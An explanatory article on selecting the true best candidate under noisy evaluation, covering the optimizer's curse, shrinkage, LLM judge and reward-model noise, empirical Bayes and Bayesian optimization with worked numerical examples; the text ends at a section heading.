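# Selecting the true optimum of a learned reward model under noisy evaluation

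## What it means to find the true optimum of a noisy reward

Selection under noisy evaluation is the problem of picking the best of several options when every available measurement of their quality contains error. AI developers constantly face this problem when they choose one answer out of sixteen drafts, one prompt out of four rewrites, or one setting out of a range. They choose by score because nobody can observe quality directly, so the top option may rank first because of an error in its favor. Statisticians, auction theorists and decision analysts studied the problem long before language models existed, and much of the theory comes from them.

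Each option, or candidate, has a true reward R, which is the quality the selector wants, and a score S, which is the number an evaluator gives it. The true optimum is the candidate with the largest R, but the selector sees only S.

### Reward models, judges and best-of-N

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained on human comparisons to output a number instead of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences among answers. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the person prefers the longer answer.

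Training on many such pairs assumes that every answer has an unobserved reward r, and that a person prefers answer i to answer j with probability σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that training adjusts the model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained network then turns a prompt and an answer into a single number in one pass. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every score would change none of the probabilities, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

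A developer can use an ordinary language model as a judge without retraining it, by giving it the question, the answer and a grading guide and asking for a grade. The judge usually samples its text at random, so the same answer can get a different grade from one run to the next.

The simplest way to use either evaluator is best-of-N, which samples N answers from a model, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Whether or Where?* that this procedure searches for the reward model's maximum and depends only on the order of the scores. With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time. A reward model's average accuracy over all answers is therefore weak evidence of how well it will select, since selection happens almost entirely in that top band.

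No selection rule can do better on average than picking the candidate with the highest true reward, which perfect scores would make possible. If true rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 candidates lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 lies 1.77 above it, figures that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses for its selection model. For N candidates, this expected maximum grows no faster than the square root of 2 ln N, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites in its analysis of best-of-N, so increasing N brings diminishing returns even with perfect scores.

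### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a selector compares three candidates whose true rewards are all zero, and each score equals the true reward plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each score is unbiased, because any one candidate's scores average zero over many repetitions. But the selector keeps only the highest of the three scores, which is negative only when all three errors are negative, or one time in eight. This highest score averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so it overstates the chosen candidate's true reward by about 0.85 on average.

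The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the highest estimate to overstate the true value of the option it belongs to. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry reprints their example. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. With thirty candidates instead of three, it reaches about twice the standard deviation of the error, a textbook figure that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

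Three identical candidates are an extreme case. When true rewards differ, the best candidate is more often selected for its higher true reward, and the overstatement shrinks. Smith and Winkler simulated this too, but an error in their program made the overstatement shrink much too fast. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives new figures, some of which follow. Distances are in standard deviations of the error.

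| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance that the best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper reported 0.22. The correct value is more than twice that, so the curse remains sizeable even when the candidates' true values differ by as much as the noise.

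The optimizer's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auction theory. When contractors bid on a job and each misjudges the cost a little, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and stands to lose money. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, notes that the two have a similar mathematical structure.

Three unbiased numbers can yield a biased one because an unbiased score is right on average only when the true reward is fixed and the error varies. A selector knows the score but not the true reward, so it needs the average true reward of candidates with that score. To calculate this, it must start from a prior, the distribution of true reward it assumes among candidates before seeing any scores. Combining the prior with the score and the error distribution gives the posterior mean, which is the candidate's expected true reward given its score.

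If a selector's prior is certain that all three candidates have a true reward of zero, the winner's posterior mean is zero whatever its score. If true rewards and errors are instead both normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores one point above average has an expected true reward half a point above average. This pull toward the prior mean is called shrinkage. Choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean is the remedy that Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism".

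### How good the winner is, and which candidate should win

In the example with three candidates whose true values are all zero, the estimate of the winner's value is off by 0.85, but the choice loses no reward because the candidates are equally good. Gelman makes the same point about decision problems in general, where the curse is that we overestimate the value of the option we choose, not that we choose badly. Estimating the winner's value and selecting the winner are separate tasks, and a method can improve one without improving the other.

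Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the candidates when their scores are equally noisy and share a prior mean. For example, suppose three candidates score 9, 8 and 6, the prior mean is 5, and the correction moves each score halfway to 5. The posterior means are 7, 6.5 and 5.5, so every estimate drops but the same candidate still wins. Because best-of-N depends only on order, a developer who adds this correction gets a more accurate estimate of the reward but selects the same answer.

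When some scores are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change which option is selected, because the correction lowers some scores much more than others. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each with a label that estimates its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. Each of the other nine is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine of these boxes hold 45 coins. A selector that goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, while one that discounts the noisy labels enough takes the box with 50.

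The boxes also fit an identity from *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how companies choose among versions tested in randomized experiments. The winner's label overstates its own contents by 60 − 45 = 15 coins and the best box's contents by 60 − 50 = 10. The difference of 5 coins is the regret, which is what the selector lost by not choosing the best box. *Valuing Winners* compared several corrections in simulation and found that no method did best on all three quantities. Uncorrected averages kept regret lowest. When the versions were similar, choosing on one part of the data and estimating on the rest gave better estimates of the winner's value, but this does little for selection because it leaves less data for the choice.

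### Trial noise and fixed error

The examples so far treat a candidate's error as one quantity. For an AI evaluator it helps to divide it in two:

S = R + B + e

Here B is the fixed error, which stays the same each time the same evaluator scores the same candidate, and e is the trial noise, which is drawn anew at each evaluation.

Suppose an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" is clear and mostly right but contains one false sentence, and its true reward is 7 out of 10. A judge that samples its replies at random grades the answer three times and gives 6, 8 and 7. The trial noise is −1, +1 and 0, and the fixed error is zero. A trained reward model gives the same answer a 9. Its weights are fixed and its computation involves no sampling, so it gives 9 every time. It has no trial noise but a fixed error of +2, perhaps because the people who supplied its training comparisons liked confident prose.

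If the false sentence were more serious and the answer deserved only a 5, the judge could still give 6, 8 and 7, this time with a fixed error of +2. More grades from that judge could never distinguish the two situations, because R and B affect every grade only through their sum, which is the same in both.

The division between trial noise and fixed error matters mainly when the selector can score each candidate more than once, because with a single score the optimizer's curse depends on the total error. Suppose the selector scores each of the three zero-value candidates 100 times and averages the scores. If the error is all trial noise, the overstatement falls from 0.85 to 0.085. If the error is all fixed and independent across candidates, the overstatement stays at 0.85. If each kind of error contributes half the variance, the overstatement falls to about 0.60, and more averaging would barely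 lower it.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models 50 times each which of two answers was better, for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict, and on one question 56% did. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts on easier comparisons should flip less often. Much of this noise comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model samples its words. In a small check on 30 items, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Some inconsistency also remained at temperature 0 in Yagubyan's tests.

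A judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100, and compared their scores with the average of nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores were 23 points too high on average and correlated with the human ratings at only 0.275. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score all three times for 92.3%, was about 10 points too high on average and correlated at 0.340. Both judges are weak by current standards, so the size of these errors may not apply to stronger ones.

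The pattern is not limited to the weakest models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but were biased by the order of the answers. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points and Gemini's by 12.5.

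A fixed error does not always harm selection. If LLaMA-3-8B's only error had been to add 23 points to every answer, its ranking would have been perfect. The part of B that differs between candidates damages selection, and it shows up here as the low correlation. The part common to all candidates matters for estimating how good the winner is, or when different judges have scored different candidates. This common part can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 judges and found that the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points out of 1,000 on the same Portuguese essays, although all 12 correlated with human scores about equally well.

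Whether an error counts as fixed also depends on what the selector varies when repeating an evaluation. In Yagubyan's tests, rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases he tried. An error that is constant under one wording becomes variable, and therefore partly visible, when the selector averages over many wordings. In Sunkavalli's audit, replacing the judge with a newer version moved scores by up to 133 points. These comparisons can't reveal errors that persist across every wording and version.

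### What a selector may or may not know

Computing a posterior mean requires three distributions. The first is the prior, which describes how true reward varies among the candidates. The second is the distribution of trial noise, which a selector can learn by scoring the same candidates again. The third is the distribution of the fixed error, B, including how much B varies between candidates, how often it takes extreme values, and whether it tends to be larger for bad candidates than for good ones. Learning this third distribution requires information from outside the evaluator, such as human ratings or a test with known answers.

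Hu and Tang model AI systems that test changes to themselves. They assume that the test errors are normal and have two parts, one shared by all candidates and one specific to each. If the selector knows the prior and the error distribution, the rule with the highest expected improvement in a single round is to adopt the change with the largest posterior mean, provided that this mean is positive. Hu and Tang estimated the errors from item-by-item test results, but they needed a separate pilot to estimate the prior, in which they also scored every candidate on 600 additional questions.

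Practical settings differ mainly in what the selector knows about the prior and the error. A textbook decision problem gives the prior and the error distribution as premises. A best-of-N system with a single reward model has no trial noise, so repeating the evaluation cannot reduce its error. A developer who reruns a judge can measure the trial noise as precisely as the budget allows, but may still not know the prior or the distribution of the error that repetition cannot reduce. A selector may also have a complete set of assumptions that are wrong. Hard selection then favours the candidates for which those assumptions fail, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls Goodhart's Curse.

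## Choosing among scored alternatives when the noise is known

Decision analysts often have one estimate for each alternative and know roughly how accurate it is. If they also know how much such alternatives usually differ, they can compute every posterior mean exactly.

### The correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse*, ranking the alternatives by posterior mean, takes one line of arithmetic when the prior and the errors are normal. Suppose true rewards have mean m and variance s². Candidate i has score y_i, and its error has mean zero and variance v_i and does not depend on its true reward. The posterior mean is

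m + [s²/(s² + v_i)] (y_i − m)

The fraction in brackets is the shrinkage factor, the share of the variance in such scores that comes from real differences in reward. If the score has no noise, the factor is 1 and the score is unchanged. If the noise variance equals s², the factor is 1/2, and if it is nine times s², the factor is 1/10. v_i includes both fixed error and trial noise.

Choosing by posterior mean removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the noise variances are right. The scores determine the posterior means, so the selector makes the same choice whenever it sees the same set of scores. Averaged over all those occasions, the chosen candidate's true reward equals its posterior mean by definition. The average gap between the two is therefore zero for every set of scores, and so zero overall.

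As a numerical check, suppose three candidates have true rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their scores add noise with variance 1. The highest score averages 1.20. That candidate's true reward averages 0.60, and so does its posterior mean, which is half its score because the shrinkage factor is 1/2.

A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the correction only produces new estimates, so the selector faces the same problem again. This is wrong if the prior is right, for the reason just given, but partly right if the prior is wrong. If the selector in this example assumed that true rewards had variance 4, it would use a factor of 0.8 and expect 0.96 from the winner, but still get 0.60. If it assumed a variance of 0.25, it would expect 0.24 and again get 0.60. It picks the same candidate in all these cases because the noise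 is equal across candidates.

### When the top score loses

In the next example, the noise differs between candidates. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Candidate A scores 3.0 with noise variance 4, and candidate B scores 1.5 with noise variance 0.25.

| | Score | Noise variance | Shrinkage factor | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
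| B | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.45 |

B wins even though its score is half of A's. A would have needed a score above 6 to overtake B, and under this prior fewer than 1 in 250 candidates as noisy as A would score that high.

The difference between the two true rewards has a mean of 0.6 in B's favor and a standard deviation of 1, so A is still the better candidate with probability 0.27. A selector who takes B gets on average 0.17 less true reward than one who could see both true rewards, and a selector who takes A gets 0.77 less.

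B's lead also depends on the prior. If the prior mean rises from 0 to 2 and the variance stays at 1, A's posterior mean becomes 2.2 and B's becomes 1.6. The two tie at a prior mean of 1. Shrinkage pulls A strongly toward the average candidate, which hurts A only if the average candidate is poor. A wider prior also favors A. With a prior mean of 0, A wins if the variance is above 3.5, because a true reward near 3 is no longer so surprising.

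None of this can happen when the alternatives have equal noise and a common prior, because shrinkage then preserves their ranking. This also holds for non-normal priors, as long as the noise is normal. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) prove that the posterior mean never falls as the score rises. They show that its slope at any score equals the posterior variance of the true reward divided by the noise variance, which can't be negative.

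They also give an example where the noise isn't normal and the order does reverse. Let the true reward be −1 or +1 and the error −10 or +10, with all four combinations equally likely. A score of 9 can only be −1 + 10, and a score of −9 can only be 1 − 10, so the candidate that scores −9 is better.

### Two thousand noisy trials

In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) works through a larger example of the normal case, a hypothetical government program that runs randomized trials of 2,000 health interventions. The interventions' true quality and the noise in each trial both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An intervention with a measured effect of 4 has an expected quality of 2, because on average half of the measured effect is noise.

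Neyman points out that this discount applies in the same proportion to every trial, including those nobody would select, so it isn't a penalty for having picked the best result. The formula therefore doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If the prior is known, a score of 4 has the same posterior mean whether it was the highest of three scores or of 2,000.

In his second batch, a thousand trials have noise of standard deviation 1 and another thousand have noise of standard deviation 3. The shrinkage factor for the noisier group is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so a measured effect of 10, about the largest in the batch, implies an expected quality of 1, only the 84th percentile of all interventions.

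Ranking by measured effect would fill the top ten from the noisy group, while ranking by posterior mean would almost certainly fill it from the precise group. The posterior means have a standard deviation of 0.71 in the precise group and only 0.32 in the noisy group, so the best among a thousand trials averages about 2.3 in the precise group and about 1.0 in the noisy group. Ranking by measured effect therefore loses more than half the available benefit.

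The intervention with the highest posterior mean probably still comes from the precise group, even if the noisy interventions are better on average by a full standard deviation. In that case, the typical noisy intervention has a higher posterior mean than the typical precise one, and about half of the top ten come from each group. But the highest posterior mean in the noisy group averages only about 2.0, compared with 2.3 in the precise group.

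Neyman then supposes that the reader no longer knows how noisy each trial was. The reader must infer how noisy a trial probably was from the size of its measured effect, and a very large effect suggests a noisy trial. Under his formula, the expected quality is 0.64 for a measured effect of 2.5 but only 0.52 for an effect of 4.5. It then rises again, returning to 0.64 at an effect of about 6.4.

If the noise levels have no upper limit, expected quality may never rise again as the measured effect grows. Neyman tries a log-normal distribution of noise levels, with most between 1 and 3 and a few much larger. Expected quality then peaks at 0.57, for a measured effect of about 2.8, and is lower for any larger effect. Each trial's noise is still normal, but not knowing its size is enough to make the highest score a worse choice than a moderate one.

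### The best bet and the likeliest winner

A selector who wants the true optimum might prefer to choose the candidate most likely to be the best. With two candidates and normal distributions, this is always the candidate with the higher posterior mean, as it was with B, because the difference between the two rewards is as likely to fall above its mean as below it.

With more candidates, the option with the highest mean may not be the one most likely to be best. Suppose one option is known to be worth exactly 1.0, while the values of ten others are uncertain, with independent normal distributions of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2. The known option has the highest mean, but it is the best of the eleven only if all ten others fall below 1.0. Each has a 60% chance of doing so, and the chance that all ten do is 0.6%. Each uncertain option has a nearly 10% chance of being the best, about seventeen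 times as high as the known option's.

Even so, a selector who must choose now and wants the most reward should take the option with the highest expected reward, although it is almost certainly not the best. The best of the ten uncertain options is worth about 3.6 on average, but the selector doesn't know which one it is, and picking any one of them yields 0.5 on average. The probability of being best is the right criterion when only first place counts, as in a contest to name the top candidate.

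The selector can expect a higher reward if it can measure again before choosing. One exact test of one uncertain option would raise the expected reward from 1.0 to 1.57, because the selector can switch to that option if the result is good and otherwise keep the known one. Exact tests of all ten would raise it to about 3.6. Testing the known option would not raise it. Another commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly separates exploring from choosing, arguing that research should test whether promising options are as good as they seem and that the final choice should penalize any remaining uncertainty. The posterior mean already applies such a penalty to high scores by shrinking them.

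### What one score per candidate leaves open

So far, the noise variances have been given. Suppose instead that a selector has only one score for each of a million candidates. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.

These scores could come from a prior variance of 1.9 and a noise variance of 0.1, or from a prior variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1.9. The shrinkage factor is 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so a candidate that scores 3 has an expected true reward of either 2.85 or 0.15. Scoring more candidates wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same distribution of scores, which identifies only the sum of the two variances. If we assume the noise is normal, a distinctly non-normal distribution of scores, such as one with two separate humps, can limit how much of the spread the noise could account for.

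When the noise is equal across candidates, this ignorance doesn't change which one to choose, but it matters when the selector can also choose an option outside the list. If that option is known to be worth 1.0, the candidate that scores 3 is clearly better than it in one case and clearly worse in the other.

When noise is uneven, candidates can be ranked using the total variance of their scores, without knowing how much of it is noise. Let T_i = s² + v_i be the total variance of scores with the same noise level as candidate i's. The posterior mean is then m + s²(y_i − m)/T_i. The unknown s² is the same for every candidate, so the order depends only on (y_i − m)/T_i. In Neyman's second batch, the total variances are 2 and 10. Anyone who knows which trials belong to which group can estimate both from the results and rank all 2,000 interventions correctly.

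But this works only if both groups have the same prior. The second group could also have a variance of 10 because its interventions differ more, with a prior variance of 9 and a noise variance of 1. The factor would then be 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the top results in that group would be almost as good as they look. We can't distinguish these two cases with only one score per candidate.

### Learning the prior from the scores

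When the noise variance is known from another source, the selector can estimate the prior from the scores themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. Suppose a thousand scores have an average of 5 and a variance of 2, and the selector knows that the noise variance is 0.5. It takes 5 as the prior mean and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 as the prior variance, which gives a shrinkage factor of 1.5/2 = 0.75. If it wrongly believed that the noise variance was 1.5, the same scores would give a factor of 0.25.

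With few candidates, the estimated prior is very uncertain. If scores have a true variance of 2, the variance computed from four of them lies between about 0.23 and 5.2 nine times out of ten. With a known noise variance of 1, the low end would suggest that the candidates don't differ at all, and the high end that nearly all of the spread is real. Hu and Tang, whose selection model came up earlier, avoided this by estimating the prior in a separate pilot.

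The best-known formula of this kind is the James–Stein estimator of 1961. For k candidates with scores y_i and equal noise variance v, it multiplies each score's distance from a fixed point m by 1 − (k − 2)v/Σ(y_i − m)². With ten candidates, v = 1 and a sum of squares of 16, this factor is 0.5. James and Stein proved that with three or more candidates, the adjusted scores have a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are.

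The guarantee covers the total over all candidates, so the estimate for any one of them, including the winner, can get worse. The basic formula can also reverse the ranking, because its factor turns negative when the scores lie very close to m. The usual remedy is to replace a negative factor with zero.

Tweedie's formula, which a commenter under Neyman's post recommends, does without a normal prior. Let f(y) be the density of scores across all candidates, that is, how common scores near y are. If the noise is normal with the same variance v for every candidate, the posterior mean at score y is

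y + v × (slope of ln f at y)

The density f is a normal curve averaged over all possible true rewards. Differentiating that curve multiplies it by (true reward − y)/v, so the slope of f at y is f(y) times the average of that factor among candidates that score y. Dividing by f(y) and solving for the average true reward gives the formula. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues use the same derivative to prove that the posterior mean never falls.

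Where higher scores are rarer, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. For the normal scores with variance 2, the slope at a score of 3 is −1.5. The posterior mean is 2.85 with v = 0.1 and 0.15 with v = 1.9, the same as before. Tweedie's formula replaces the prior with something the selector can observe, but the selector must still know v. The slope is also hardest to estimate among the top scores, where candidates are fewest and the selector most needs it.

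The noise variance has to come from knowledge of how the score was produced. If a test consists of independent questions, the number of questions gives a rough estimate. For example, a system that answers 80% of 400 questions correctly has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Scoring the same answer repeatedly measures only the trial noise and misses the fixed error, which is the same each time. If the selector leaves out the fixed error, empirical Bayes will count it as real differences between candidates and shrink the scores too little.

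### Known noise and an unknown prior

A selector sometimes knows the noise in each score but has no prior and too few scores to estimate one. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (Algorithmic Learning Theory, 2026) study this case. In their model, n boxes each hold a hidden reward drawn from the same unknown distribution. The selector sees an estimate of each reward, with normal noise of known size, and may open one box. The model comes from a 2012 paper by Bax and colleagues on advertising auctions, where the reward is the rate at which people click on an ad. A learning algorithm predicts that rate more accurately for audiences on which it has more data.

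Bax and colleagues compared two selection rules. The naive rule picks the alternative with the highest estimate y_i, while the linear rule picks the one with the highest y_i − cσ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of the noise. They proved that the linear rule with a small positive c beats the naive rule, but left open how good either rule is. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that both can be arbitrarily bad compared with a selector that knows the prior.

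The 2023 preprint's example for the naive rule mixes a few extremely noisy boxes with many whose contents are measured exactly. With a thousand boxes, about 41 are noisy and the other 959 are exact. Each box holds 1,000 coins with probability 1 in 1,000 and is otherwise empty, so the average is one coin per box. Taking the best exact box yields 617 coins on average. The naive rule almost always takes a noisy box, because the largest positive error among the 41 exceeds any real prize, and its average is provably at most four coins. The size of this gap depends on the rare large prize. If rewards instead follow an exponential distribution, where large values become rare much faster, the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes.

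A linear rule fails when the noise levels span too wide a range for any single penalty. Three boxes show why:

| Score | Noise (standard deviation) | Posterior mean if rewards are exponential with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 1.04 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The middle box is clearly the best choice. The linear rule ranks it above the first box only if the penalty c is greater than 4, and above the third only if c is less than 3, so no value of c ranks it first. A score of 400 is plausible, because the luckiest of about 30,000 boxes with that much noise would score about that high.

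Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that this conflict occurs, using one exact box, a few slightly noisy boxes and a great many very noisy ones. Their proof holds in the limit of large n and has no bearing on a choice among sixteen answers. It uses n^(1/5626) slightly noisy boxes, a number that reaches 2 only when n has nearly 1,700 digits. The three-box example shows that the conflict can also arise on a small scale, but not how often.

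The proposed policy discards the noisiest boxes and applies the naive rule to the rest. It is hard to know how many to discard, because noise is large or small only relative to the rewards, and the selector doesn't know how the rewards are distributed. The policy therefore picks a number α uniformly at random between 0 and 1, keeps the fraction α of boxes with the least noise, and takes the highest score among them. This requires only the order of the noise levels, not their values.

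Its guarantee depends on what the paper calls a "small tail" condition, which limits how many boxes may have very large noise. "Tail" here refers to the noise levels across boxes, since each individual error is normal. In the preprint's version, at least cn of the n boxes, for some fraction c, must have noise with a standard deviation of at most M/(5√(2 ln n)), where M is the expected best reward among cn boxes. For a thousand boxes, this limit is about M/19. All the errors in that group are then below M/5 at least half the time, and when they are, the group's highest-scoring box is nearly as good as its best one.

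Under this condition, the policy's expected reward is at least c²/20 of what a "prophet" who sees inside every box would get. If half the boxes have low enough noise, this bound is 1.25%. The bound covers even the worst possible distribution of rewards, and typical results can be far better. With a thousand exponentially distributed rewards and no noise, the bound is 5%, but the policy would average about 87% of the prophet's reward. It would lose the other 13% by discarding good boxes unnecessarily.

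A second version needs fewer low-noise boxes but assumes that rewards have a monotone hazard rate, which roughly means that large rewards are no more common than under an exponential distribution. It keeps the n^α least noisy boxes. Among 10,000 boxes, 100 low-noise ones are enough for a guarantee, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.04% of the prophet's reward.

Even a selector that knows the prior can do poorly when the boxes are much noisier. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show this for rewards distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. When too few boxes have low noise, even picking the box with the highest posterior mean under the correct prior can't guarantee a fixed fraction of the prophet's reward. With still more noise, this rule does little better than opening a box at random.

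## Finding the peak of a curve measured with uneven noise

The alternatives so far were separate, so once the prior was known, one health trial's result gave almost no information about another intervention. When the candidates are points on a curve, such as possible dates for a sale, neighbouring points usually have similar true rewards, so a selector can check a surprisingly high reading against the readings around it.

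### A trader with a noisy forecast

In a forum post, *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, Roman Malov imagines a trader named Veronica who must pick one moment in the month to sell her stock. Her profit depends on the moment x and is highest at x = 0.25, but she can't see the profit curve. She has only a slow computer that picks a random moment and calculates the profit there. She runs it N times and sells at the moment with the highest calculated profit.

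If the readings are exact, taking only one amounts to choosing at random, and her average profit from this method rises steadily as the number of readings, N, increases.

Malov then adds normally distributed noise to each reading. The noise averages zero everywhere, but its standard deviation grows with time because distant events are harder to forecast. In 1,000 simulated months, Veronica's choices form two clusters, one near the true peak and one in the noisy region. Taking many more readings now lowers her average profit, which eventually falls below that of a random choice.

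To see how this happens in a simplified version, suppose half of all readings fall early in the month, when they are exact and the profit is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The other half fall late in the month, when the true profit is always 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Number of readings | Average profit from selling at the highest reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
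| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.09 |

The first few readings help because they probably include a good early moment. But no early reading can exceed 1, while each late reading has a 2.3% chance of doing so. Among 200 readings, there is a 90% chance that at least one late reading exceeds 1, in which case Veronica earns nothing.

Picking the point with the highest reading ignores the low readings, so they can't offset readings that are high by chance. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general result that if reliability varies enough between options, the top score can predictably belong to an option that isn't the best.

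### Fitting a whole curve

Malov fixes this by having Veronica infer the shape of the curve from all her readings. She assumes that profit has a single smooth peak, and each of her hypotheses specifies the peak's height and position. Her prior gives high peaks a low probability. After each reading she updates the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes' rule, and at the end she sells at the peak of the most probable one. With this method, her average profit again rises with the number of readings.

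This works because a high peak late in the month would also imply high readings nearby. If one late reading is very high and its neighbours are low, a late peak would explain the high reading but not the low ones. The low readings, which the old rule ignored, now count against a late peak, as does the prior.

The remedy depends on Veronica knowing that there is only one peak and fixing two constants of her model in advance. If the real curve had two peaks, the fit could settle on the lower one, and further readings could make her more confident in it. Her scepticism about high peaks protects her from flukes, but it would slow her down if the true peak were unusually high.

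Malov notes that none of Veronica's hypotheses matches the process that generates her readings, and that this did little harm here. The approximate model still put the peak in roughly the right place, but one favourable case doesn't show that a wrong model is generally safe.

The day most likely to be the peak can also differ from the day with the highest expected profit. Suppose Veronica assigns a 40% probability to the peak being on day 10, 30% to day 20 and 30% to day 21. Selling on the peak day earns 100, selling one day off earns 80, and selling on any other day earns nothing. Selling on day 10 earns only 40 on average, while selling on day 20 earns 54 because it still earns 80 if the peak is on day 21.

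### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process is a prior over curves that doesn't require the curve to have a single peak. It treats the true rewards at any set of points as jointly normal, with a covariance that is larger for points closer together. Engineers use it in Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for maximizing a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) gives tuning neural networks as a popular use, where a single evaluation can take hours and the number of evaluations is typically limited to a few hundred.

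Given a list of readings y, the posterior mean at any point x is

m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + V)⁻¹ (y − m)

Here m(x) is the prior mean at x, and m is the vector of prior means at the measured points. K holds the covariances between the true rewards at the measured points, k(x) holds their covariances with the true reward at x, and V holds the covariances between the measurement errors. The term y − m is the difference between each reading and its prior mean. Multiplying by (K + V)⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy readings and to readings that largely repeat one another. Multiplying by k(x) then gives the adjustment to the prior mean at x, with more influence from points whose rewards are closely related to the reward at x. For a single reading taken at x, the formula reduces to the shrinkage used for separate alternatives.

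Suppose the true rewards at two points each have prior mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and each reading has independent noise of variance 1. A reading of 3 at the first point alone gives that point a posterior mean of 1.5. If the second point reads 0, the first point's posterior mean falls to 1.21 and the second's is 0.71. If both read 3, both posterior means are 1.93.

When errors are independent, V has the noise variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and uneven noise only makes the diagonal entries differ. *Bayesian Optimization* (Garnett, 2023) gives an example much like Veronica's, with 50 readings whose noise rises steadily from left to right. The readings cover the range fairly evenly, but posterior uncertainty grows from left to right.

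Users rarely know the noise variances. According to Frazier, they most commonly assume that the variance is the same everywhere and estimate it along with the other parameters. With Veronica's data, this would give too much weight to the late readings and too little to the early ones. Frazier also mentions a method that fits a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the noise variance, which lets the variance change along the curve.

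### Choosing the highest posterior mean

A selector who wants the most reward on average should choose the point with the highest posterior mean, for the same reason as with separate alternatives. If the readings are exact and the selector accepts only measured points, this is the point with the highest reading. If the readings are noisy, the point with the highest reading may not have the highest posterior mean.

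Garnett calls it "nonsensical" to judge a search by its highest noisy reading. He compares a set of very noisy readings, whose highest value is almost certainly a fluke, with a set of exact readings whose maximum is lower. Judging by the highest reading would favour the first set, although those readings reveal little about where the curve is high. He accepts the highest reading as a reasonable approximation when the noise is small compared with the real variation in the curve.

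The point with the highest posterior mean may never have been measured. Garnett argues that whether to choose such a point depends on how much one trusts the model, and suggests that limiting the choice to measured points may be prudent if the model could be wrong.

The highest reading is less harmful as a guide to where to measure next. Many searches use expected improvement, a rule that picks the point expected to exceed the current best value by the most. Noise makes the current best value uncertain. *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three stand-ins for it: the highest posterior mean anywhere, the highest posterior mean among measured points, and the highest reading. For the first two, the paper proves upper bounds on the total reward lost over the search. For the highest reading, it proves a weaker result for two common types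 of covariance: either the average loss per measurement tends to zero, or a noisy measure of the final loss shrinks quickly. These results assume that the true curve comes from the Gaussian process.

### One high reading or five good ones

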